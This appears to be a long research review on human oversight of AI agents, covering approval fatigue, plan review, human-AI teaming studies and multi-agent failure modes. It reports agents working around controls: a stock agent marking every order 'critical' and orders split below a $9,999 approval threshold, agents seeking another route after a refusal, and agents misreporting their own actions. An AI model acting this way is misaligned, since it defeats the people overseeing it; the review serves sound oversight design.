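Asking a human for approval more often could let more dangerous actions through if the reviewer's attention declines with each prompt. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows how this could happen, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 in total, as dangerous.

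An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions at or above a chosen threshold go to a person, and the rest run without review. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the best policy is to send almost every action for review, partly because Turan's penalty for running an action that should be blocked is 50 times the penalty for asking about a safe one.

The model then makes the reviewer tire:

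reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews beyond C)

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before reliability begins to fall. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The fiftieth review is 25 beyond capacity, so its reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 50%. From the sixty-fifth review on, reliability stays at 20%.

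| Capacity C | Best share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 checks all 125 actions, about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones get through, compared with about 35 if the reviewer checks only 80 actions. Each safe action in the queue leaves the reviewer more tired for later, possibly dangerous ones. But reviewing too few actions is also harmful because the guard lets more dangerous ones run unseen, so the best policy balances these two kinds of miss.

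Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. The model therefore shows that extra prompts can reduce safety, but not that they do so in any real workplace.

The simulated reviewer also never rests. By the model's formula, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 actions each could handle all 125 without missing anything, or one reviewer could do so by recovering fully after every 25. The model therefore supports adding breaks and reviewers as well as reducing prompts.

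The number of actions counted as dangerous is also open to dispute. One action labelled as needing approval discards code that a developer has not yet shared, which may be what the developer wants. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers, agreement among them was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe.

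### Human data on fatigue

Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as sessions went on, as the model predicts, but they were much less reliable from the start. They caught about 17% of these commands early on and 5% later, whereas reliability in the model starts at 100% and never falls below 20%. If people guarding their own systems performed that badly, showing them fewer prompts would not be enough to make human approval dependable.

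Reviews of finished code show how people's approval decisions change over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

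Yu and colleagues favour habit over justified trust as the explanation, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. This is weak evidence, because better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. They also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against the idea that the agents had improved. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

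The shape of the decline is also uncertain. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for sudden changes in how often people approved code in AI code review and found a steady trend instead. Turan's curve stays flat until the reviewer reaches capacity and then falls. The two do not necessarily conflict, because a habit that forms over months may differ from tiredness within one session. Measuring a fatigue curve would require placing dangerous requests at random points in people's ordinary work and testing the same people repeatedly.

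### Fewer and better decisions

Organisations can instead ask people to review a plan, approve only irreversible actions, or redirect agents while they work.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. The higher rate for plans suggests that people engage with them, although users may reject a harmless plan because they want a different approach. A plan also shows how the steps fit together. The purchasing manager could see from a plan that three small orders were really one large order, which would be hard to tell from three separate prompts.

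People can rubber-stamp plans too. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Often they expected to inspect the result later or could reverse it. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Engineers approved 82% of plans in another company's system, which required their approval before coding.

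Felder and colleagues built a tool that displays the assumptions in a coding agent's plan and lets developers comment on or edit particular parts. Sixteen developers used both this tool and the planning features in existing coding agents. With the new tool, a larger share of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They also felt more in control, but spent longer reviewing. Even careful review of a plan cannot catch a wrong account number that the agent enters later, and agents often depart from their plans.

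Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would eliminate most requests. Anthropic's February study estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through its public API were irreversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends using reversible versions of actions where possible, such as drafts, trial runs and moving files to a recycle bin. The purchasing agents could prepare orders as drafts, and the manager would approve only those the company could not cancel.

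Whether human approval makes agents safer depends on identifying which actions need it. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where the user had banned one kind of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools of that kind. Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a file and then publishes the file. Refusing an action may not stop the agent either, because agents often look for another way to do it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes.

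Redirection works well for mistakes that become visible gradually. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened over a risky command. Redirection is much less useful for a payment that takes a second to send. It also requires a stop control that works even if the agent ignores instructions.

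A human supervisor doesn't have to watch an agent continuously. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a method that estimates how long people take to check work, find an error, correct it and redo the later steps, then uses those estimates to choose when to pause the agent for a check. Among 48 participants, tasks took 13.54% less time with these pauses than when people checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment measured time and preference, so it is better evidence that the pauses reduce rework than that they prevent serious harm.

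## What do domain experts and working partners contribute?

Domain experts and working partners can supply facts nobody has written down, preferences nobody has stated, and judgement that fails on different cases than the agents' judgement does. Whether this improves the result depends on how good the agents already are and how the team divides the work. In experiments, people working with AI usually do better than people alone, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

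### Better than people, but not the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In almost all of them, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

The researchers compared people and AI working together with people alone, and with whichever performed better alone, people or AI. The second comparison matters more to an organisation that could give the whole job to either one. The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The combination beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell short of the better performer by 0.23.

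The losses came from decision tasks, where the person chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19). That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, since a person can supply the idea for an image while the AI fills in the routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

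It also mattered who was better to begin with. When people were better alone, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over their own performance. When the AI was better alone, adding people produced a loss of 0.54. One study in the review shows both patterns, with an AI that was equally accurate on two tasks:

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
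| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 90% |
| At least one of them right, if their errors are independent | 88% | 95% |

The last row is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the AI's errors and people's errors are unrelated. For the hotel reviews, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and people 45%, so both would be wrong in 0.27 × 0.45, or 12%, of cases. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right in the other 88%. There was room for improvement in both tasks, but only the people identifying birds made use of it. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI. If the person and the AI tend to be wrong on the same cases, the highest possible score is lower, and at worst it equals the better performer's own score.

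This review included only tasks that people and AI could each attempt alone. That excludes work where each has information the other needs, so the review offers little evidence on the most obvious reason to consult a domain expert.

### Has this changed with newer models?

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, an early sign that the losses might disappear. A larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found them again. AI agents searched for experiments involving generative AI, read them and extracted the results, with little human involvement. By 26 October 2026 the analysis covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without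 the outlying experiments.

Only 171 of the results in *AutoAnalysis* compare the human-AI combination with the better of the two working alone, while 1,955 compare it with people alone. Most experiments therefore show whether AI improves a person's work but not whether the person improves the AI's. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test older models. Newer models will probably outperform people more often, and in the 2024 review, combinations did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better performer.

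Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a reason to run further experiments, because these experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways.

People may also do badly in these experiments because most of them never find out when they were wrong, much like an engineer who never hears which valves failed in service. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the papers in the 2024 review and found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned the outcomes of their decisions. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not.

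Conversation may help too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71%, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Working with a model raised people's performance by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. People and GPT-4o together also did better than GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself.

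The researchers then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. People with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. But people plausibly get more from a fallible AI when they can ask "why?" or point out a mistake than when they can only accept or reject its answer.

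Reviews of particular professions are less conclusive. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on clinicians preliminary and highly uncertain.

### Experts and coding agents

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the person's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating took into account how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or the reverse.

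The rating reflects a person's expertise in the task, not their job or general ability. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert by specifying the rules a reconciliation script must enforce and catching the month-end case it mishandles. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust rates as a beginner.

People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. This resembles the division of labour that did well in *AutoAnalysis*, although here the users arrived at it themselves.

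Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. The comparison is between sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and broad occupational group of user. Most of the benefit therefore came from a working knowledge of the task, and deep expertise added little.

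A professional background in software mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of sessions by people in software occupations had verified success, compared with 29% of everyone else's. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%.

The comparison of occupations suggests that people who understand their problem can often succeed with the tool without being professional programmers. Anthropic goes further and concludes that subject knowledge, rather than coding skill, makes people effective with it. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because expertise at a software task often includes knowing the code. The expertise rating therefore mixes subject knowledge with coding knowledge, and nobody tested the users' coding skill separately.

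Experts got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. When a session ran into errors or failed tests, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, while the other groups did so in 5% to 7%.

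Some of this may be an artefact of the method, because models judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a person whose session is going well may sound more expert. Passing tests also count as evidence of success, although code with silent defects passes them. Programming skill helped people find silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, so the gap between programmers and others may be wider for mistakes that nobody noticed.

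### A working partner instead of a colleague

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested the effect of replacing a human colleague with an agent. They randomly paired 1,258 people with an AI agent and 976 with another person. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace with a chat window. The agent ran on GPT-4o and could write text, choose or generate images and send messages, but only a person could submit an ad. Participants did not know in advance which kind of partner they had, though nearly everyone with an agent worked it out.

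According to the latest version of the analysis, from October 2026, people working with an agent submitted 50% more ads each than people working with another person. But a person and an agent together produced about 5.8 ads, compared with about 7.6 for two people, so the agent only partly replaced the second person. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so the agent's contribution to the 5.8 ads is unknown. A person working alone might have made nearly as many.

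People paired with an agent sent 56% more messages than people paired with another person, but made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. Their partner did 58% of the writing instead of 50%. More of their messages dealt with the task and fewer were social. Among people with agents, those who kept to the task more also tended to produce more and better ads. Human pairs who kept to the task more tended to produce fewer ads, while friendlier pairs produced more. These are correlations, and people who were already comfortable with AI may have both written shorter instructions and made better ads.

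Independent raters scored the text of the human-agent ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their images 0.14 points lower. The human-agent ads were also more alike. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found a small effect of the same kind across 19 studies of creative work with AI. Similarly, in the tangram experiment, people in several mixed groups drifted towards the agents' descriptions. This similarity may not matter to a company that needs one good advertisement, but it would be a drawback for one that wants twenty different ideas to test.

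Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ detectably in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people read the report afterwards. Ads with better text got more clicks, but Ju and Aral estimate that the agents' advantage in writing raised the click rate by about 1%, too little to detect in the overall comparison.

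The agent in this experiment dates from 2024, so current models may not share its weakness with images. The broader lesson, that an agent can improve one part of a job and worsen another, is likely to last longer. An average score for the whole job may therefore not show where the human partner is still needed.

### Acting without fixed turns

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) provides a workspace in which a person and an agent can each act at any time, as colleagues do, rather than taking turns as in most chat programs. Both can edit the shared document, use tools and send messages, including several in a row. The software alerts the agent when the shared work or the agent's private search results change, when a message arrives, or when nothing has happened for a while. The agent then acts, writes to the person or keeps waiting.

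Ninety-nine people worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, divided equally among planning trips, analysing tables of data and writing the related-work section of a research paper. They then compared the joint result with the work of a fully autonomous agent that had received only the initial request. They preferred the joint result in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work.

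Users may have favoured work they had helped to produce. The autonomous agent also never received the preferences that users mentioned as they worked. The comparison is therefore good evidence that those preferences are valuable, but weaker evidence that people improved the agent's reasoning. It doesn't show whether users would have done better alone.

Collaboration lowered completion rates in tests where another language model played the user and each team had a limit of 30 steps. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 99% of its travel plans alone, but only 68% with a simulated user. Shao and colleagues then made the agent first decide whether to act, write or wait, and then choose the exact action. With that change it finished 94%, and the finished plans scored 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for the agent alone. Real users finished every session because they kept pushing the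 agent until the work was done.

Communication failures occurred in 65% of the sessions with real users. For example, agents worked without telling the person what they were doing, or summarised their own actions wrongly. In 40% of sessions the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the person had already answered or treating each request as if it were the first.

Users were least satisfied with the related-work task, at 3.06 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for data analysis. They often knew the research field well and had firm views on how to organise the papers, so they had to direct the agent step by step. Domain experts may therefore have the most to add and also find the agents most frustrating.

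Shao and colleagues also had professional travel planners and data analysts try a version with strict turn-taking. In both tasks, 70% of comparisons favoured the version without it, but the quality of the work was almost the same (0.84 against 0.81 for travel plans). Working without strict turns seems to have made the collaboration more pleasant but not much more effective.

Newer tests confirm that people can help, but only if the agent can use the help. *HAS-Bench* (2026) found that human participation improved the results of most capable agents and rescued some of their failures, but did not benefit every agent. On one level of task in *ProSoftArena* (2026), letting a person take over from an agent working in a code editor raised the success rate of a weak model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 6.7% to 66.7% and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. Results improved little when the person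 could help only at the agent's request, because the agents rarely asked.

These tests still use tasks that researchers chose. *Kolab* (2026) instead records professionals working with agents on their own problems, including what they do outside the chat window. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) extends *Collaborative Gym* to teams of different sizes. Each member has private guidance, as the engineer and the manager do, but the collaborators are simulated.

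### Does leading agents resemble leading people?

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three GPT-4o agents. The teams solved puzzles such as finding the fault in a machine. Each member held some clues that the others lacked. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the clues and decide.

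People who led agents well also tended to lead people well. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of this could reflect skill at puzzles, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after accounting for each leader's puzzle-solving, general reasoning and typing speed.

In both human and AI agent teams, successful leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers, but did not write more words. An upbeat tone was associated with success in human teams, but much less clearly in agent teams. Some leaders also found that strong human followers filtered information better than agents did and, unlike the agents, occasionally suggested a better way to approach the puzzle.

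A purchasing manager has a similar task when each agent knows about one part of an order. But the puzzles tested only whether someone can draw out what agents know, because the followers had reliable clues and took no actions of their own. A good score doesn't show that the person can tell when an agent is wrong or stop one that is doing the wrong thing.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI differs from skill at the task. People who did well alone often did well with a model, but the correlation was at most moderate (0.64 in the group with the best measurements). People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the model had and needed gained more from working with it, but they were no better at solving problems alone. An organisation that picks its best engineer to advise the agents may therefore overlook the person who works best with them.

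### When the engineer's advice helps

Suppose the pump factory flushes its equipment with a caustic cleaner that destroys one common type of valve seal. No document mentions this, so the purchasing agents cannot infer it, however capable they are. If the engineer mentions the cleaner when the manager sets the goal, the agents can rule out valves with that seal before they contact a supplier.

The information also has to reach the agent that places the order. In *TeamBench* (2026), which tests agent-only teams, the planning agent's messages contained 79% of the essential terms in a specification, but only 24% appeared in the actions of the agent that did the work. A fact from a person could get lost in the same way, so the engineer should check that the order itself specifies the seal material.

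Preferences are harder to supply in advance. The engineer may prefer a valve that the maintenance crew already knows how to service, but realise this only after seeing an unfamiliar model on the shortlist. Showing the engineer a draft shortlist would reveal such a preference while it is still easy to act on.

The engineer can also catch the agents' mistakes if the engineer's information comes from a different source. For example, if an agent has misread a pressure rating, the engineer may discover the error by testing a sample valve, but is likely to repeat it after only reading the agent's summary.

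On routine checks, the engineer could make the result worse. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time about whether a valve fits a pump, the engineer is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the agent is right in about three-quarters of those. If the engineer always has the last word, accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Overruling the agent improves accuracy only if the engineer is right more than half the time when doing so. That is likely when the engineer knows something the agent does not, such as the cleaner, but unlikely when the engineer just has a different impression of the same data sheet.

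*TeamBench* found a similar pattern among agents. A team with a planner and a checker beat a single agent by 15.7 percentage points on the 20% of tasks where the single agent did worst. On the 60% where the single agent did best, the team scored about 7 to 10 points lower than it, because the checker sometimes redirected or overwrote work that would have passed.

Good advice can also arrive too late. If a supplier's quote expires at five o'clock and the engineer replies the next morning, the better valve may cost more or no longer be available. The manager could reduce such delays by sending the engineer only orders that involve unusual fluids, pressures or temperatures.

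## Which failures of agent-only systems change when people join?

People are most likely to stop failures that start with one agent's obvious mistake or with conflicting targets. They do little about weaknesses that all the agents share, and the agents' false agreement can sway people too. Much of this is inference, because researchers have mostly studied these failures in teams without people. Experiments that include people mostly involve one agent, or several that only give advice.

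In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes and illustrate each with an invented example. The examples cannot show how often these failures occur, but readers can use them to consider what a person would have changed.

### Cascading reliability failures

In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes a mistake and the agents after it build on the result without checking it. Language models have uneven abilities, so a model that analyses a market well may misread a simple chart. For example, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer reads "10.5K units" as "105K units". The procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, the planning agent books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. The company has committed millions by the time its managers notice.

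A manager who knew the factory's usual output would probably have noticed a number ten times too large, much as the scientist in the X-ray experiments caught an error by looking at a chart of the results. Smaller errors are harder to notice. If the forecasting agent had read 10.5K as 12.5K, the number would have looked plausible, and the manager could have missed the error as easily as the programmers missed silent defects.

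Whether a person catches the error also depends on where in the chain they look. Every step after the wrong forecast is consistent with it, so the manager has to check the forecast against the sales report.

People can also start cascades. The agents in the X-ray experiments caught the scientist's mistakes, but a team that accepts its supervisor's figures without question would pass such mistakes on.

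### Communication failures

Agents can also fail because one misunderstands another's message. The sender leaves something out or uses a word loosely, and the receiver guesses what was meant instead of asking. In Reid and colleagues' example, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

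An engineer who had to approve the announcement would probably have caught this, but a press officer might have read the word the same way the agent did. Whether a person blocks the failure therefore depends on whether they know what the sender meant.

Adding people also creates more opportunities for misunderstanding. Four purchasing agents that can all write to each other form six pairs, and adding the manager and the engineer brings the total to fifteen. Reid and colleagues note that agents also struggle with ambiguous human instructions and may fail to tell a supervisor something important in a usable form. Such failures were common in *Collaborative Gym* even between one person and one agent, so the new pairs are unlikely to be more reliable than the original six.

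### Monoculture collapse

Monoculture collapse happens when agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same cases. Suppose a bank uses five fraud-detection agents adapted from one model, and criminals find a wording that this model misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Using models from different companies may only partly solve the problem, since the models often share training data and methods.

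A person cannot remove a weakness that the agents share, but can catch some of the resulting errors if the person and the agents make mistakes on different cases, as they seemed to in the bird-identification study. In the fraud example, human auditors eventually find the pattern.

The main danger for a supervisor is treating several agreeing agents as several pieces of evidence. Suppose a manager asks three purchasing agents whether a valve fits a pump, and all three say yes. Before asking, the manager thought yes and no equally likely, and each agent is right 90% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no.

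One agent's yes is nine times as likely if the valve fits (90%) as if it doesn't (10%), so it moves the odds from even to 9 to 1. If the agents' errors are independent, each further yes multiplies the odds by nine again:

9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1

If the agents always err together, the second and third answers add no information and the odds stay at 9 to 1. The manager sees the same three answers either way, but the valve is wrong once in 730 such cases if the agents err independently and once in ten if they err together.

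Real agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the three agents always give the same answer on a random tenth of questions and answer independently on the rest. If the valve fits, they all say yes with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.746. If it doesn't fit, they all say yes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.011. The odds that the valve fits when all three say yes are the ratio of these probabilities, about 68 to 1.

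| Questions on which the agents answer as one | Odds that the valve fits | How often it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 to 1 | 1 in 730 |
| 10% | About 68 to 1 | 1 in 69 |
| 50% | About 16 to 1 | 1 in 17 |
| All | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 |

Even a little overlap removes most of the apparent certainty, which affects when the manager should stop checking. Suppose a wrong valve costs $5,000 and a test that would reveal it costs $100. If the agents err independently, skipping the test costs about $7 on average, so the manager is right to skip it. If they always err together, skipping the test costs $500 on average, and a manager who assumes independence stops checking too soon.

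Three independent agents with this accuracy would disagree on 27% of questions. If the purchasing agents have almost never disagreed, the manager should treat their answers as close to one opinion.

The engineer's opinion is more useful here than another agent copy's, even if the engineer is right only 85% of the time. An independent yes from the engineer multiplies the odds by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, so odds of 9 to 1 become 51 to 1. But the engineer's answer is independent only if the agents' answers have not influenced it.

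### Conformity bias

Agents can also show conformity bias, in which one agent states something wrong, others go along with it, and their agreement puts more pressure on the rest. This differs from monoculture collapse because the agents may start with different answers. Language models tend to be agreeable, which makes the problem worse. In Reid and colleagues' example, a panel of strategy agents follows the first one to argue for social media advertising and never properly considers trade shows.

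Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They had groups of three, five or seven agents debate questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics. Each agent answered alone, then saw the others' answers and could revise its own over up to five rounds. With three agents, a correct minority was overruled in 11.4% of debates and prevailed in 7.9%. With seven, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%.

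A person who joins such a group may conform as well. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five agents. The agents supported the person's view on one issue and opposed it on the other. The arguments were the same regardless of how many agents presented them.

When the agents disagreed with the person, three agents shifted opinions towards their side significantly more than one agent did, but five agents did not, possibly because people resisted the obvious pressure. When the agents supported the person, views became more extreme with five agents than with three. One person compared the five agents to a high school clique. Six of 30 people reported pressure to agree with five agents, compared with four of 33 with three agents and one of 31 with a single agent.

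The participants did not rate larger groups of agents as better informed, which is sensible because the agents may all share one source. Three agents still shifted the participants' opinions, so agreement may sway people even when they recognise that it is weak evidence.

Song and colleagues used questions of opinion. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used questions with right answers, such as whether someone with a given job and education earned more than $50,000. The 348 participants gave a first answer, read advice from AI advisers and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was a simple prediction program that was right in exactly 70% of cases, but the programs differed in which cases they got wrong. GPT-4o wrote the explanations that came with their advice.

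Small panels of advisers made people more accurate than a single adviser did, but larger panels brought no further gain. People relied too much on advisers that strongly agreed with each other. One dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. This suggests that an orchestrator should show the manager when one of three agents disagreed, instead of combining the answers into a single recommendation.

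*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports mixed results from older experiments with robots. One found no significant conformity, another found that people conformed to a group of robots, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist. In the tangram game, Chen and colleagues found that people were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they thought was an AI, but this reluctance weakened in groups with many agents.

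A person could plausibly break a false agreement by giving their own view before reading the agents', but none of these experiments measured how agents respond to a person who disagrees with them. If the agents are too agreeable, a manager who names a favourite supplier at the start may create a different false agreement.

### Deficient theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and are likely to do. Agents that lack it may duplicate work, leave gaps or undermine each other's actions. In Reid and colleagues' example, a shop's forecasting agent predicts that demand for old game consoles will rise by 300%. The stock agent orders a large number, assuming prices will stay the same. The pricing agent responds to the same forecast by raising prices by 250%, so customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive.

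A manager who saw both plans before either agent acted could have prevented this, even without special knowledge of game consoles. Reviewing each plan separately would not have helped, because each was reasonable on its own. This is an inference, though it fits Riedl and Weidmann's finding about awareness of what a model knows.

Agents can also misjudge people, as the repeated questions in *Collaborative Gym* showed. The stock agent may also assume the manager knows about the price rise when nobody has mentioned it.

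### Mixed motives

In the last of the six modes, each agent successfully pursues its own target and the organisation does worse as a result. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with the $9,999 orders described earlier. Before the orders were split, the budget agent had delayed orders to save cash, and the stock agent had responded by marking every order "critical". The budget agent then required the chief financial officer's approval.

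A person already has a role in this example, but the stock agent works around them. The approval rule makes things worse because it prompts the splitting. A person with authority over both agents could do more by deciding how much spare stock is worth its cost and instructing both agents accordingly. The results for lead agents in *Worse Together* offer some support for this.

| Failure mode | Likely effect of adding a person | Basis |
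|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Blocks large errors if the person checks the original data; often misses plausible ones | One scientist with several agents; programmers with one agent |
| Communication failures | Clears up terms the person knows, but adds handoffs | Sessions with one person and one agent; otherwise inference |
| Monoculture collapse | Leaves the shared weakness alone; may catch its results by checking independently | Calculation, and one task where people and AI did better together |
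| Conformity bias | Could block it by dissenting early, or worsen it by conforming | Experiments on people's responses; the agents' responses are inference |
| Deficient theory of mind | Blocks it if the person sees the agents' plans together in time | Inference |
| Mixed motives | Blocks it by ranking the targets; an approval threshold alone may worsen it | Experiments with a lead agent; otherwise inference |

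### Failures in recorded runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a list of failures drawn from records of agent teams at work. Annotators read more than 150 records from five systems, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and noted what went wrong without a fixed list of failures to look for. The researchers grouped these notes into a list, then tested it by having three people label the same records separately. Agreement between the three, corrected for chance, was 0.24 out of 1 at first and rose to 0.88 after the researchers rewrote, merged and split the definitions.

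The resulting list, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. The percentages are each group's share of the failures found in more than 200 records.

| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Disobeying the task or the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against its own reasoning |
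| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, checking incorrectly |

The records come from agents working without people, so the effect of a person on each group of failures is again an inference. A supervisor could reduce some specification issues by describing the task more clearly and stating when the work is finished. Someone watching could also stop an agent that keeps repeating a step. But clearer instructions would not restore an agent's lost conversation history.

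People are less able to notice or correct misalignment between agents, because much of it consists of omissions. The engineer can answer a question about valve seals only if an agent asks it. Withheld information is also hard to notice in a record, because the reader has to know that it existed.

Organisations most often have people do verification, although verification failures are the smallest group. A good final check could still catch the consequences of earlier failures, but it would not prevent those failures, and the work might need redoing. The experiments on silent defects also suggest that people would make some of the same verification mistakes as agents, particularly checking too little.

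The shares are dated, because Cemri and colleagues tested systems running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, and better models probably fail in different proportions. The systems they tested completed between 13% and 59% of their tasks. The researchers expected some of the problems to persist with better models, because organisations of capable people also fail when they are poorly structured. When they improved the roles and structure of one system, its success rate rose by as much as 15.6%, but that did not make it reliable.

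### Would a human moderator do better?

Many teams have a moderator who guides the discussion or chooses the final answer. Pitre and colleagues analysed 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer, and labelled 1,379 of them (42.9%) with a moderator or hierarchy failure. That label also appeared in 12.0% of a sample of successful debates.

The 42.9% overstates how often moderators were at fault. In 856 of the debates, there was "unstable coordination", meaning that the group drifted or kept switching answers, which can happen without a moderator. Weak oversight between rounds appeared in 348, or 10.8% of all the failed debates. In these, the moderating agent did not ask the right follow-up question, insist on a check or make sure a correction survived into the next round. In 219, the final step produced the wrong answer although the agents' responses pointed to a better one. A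 debate could have more than one of these problems.

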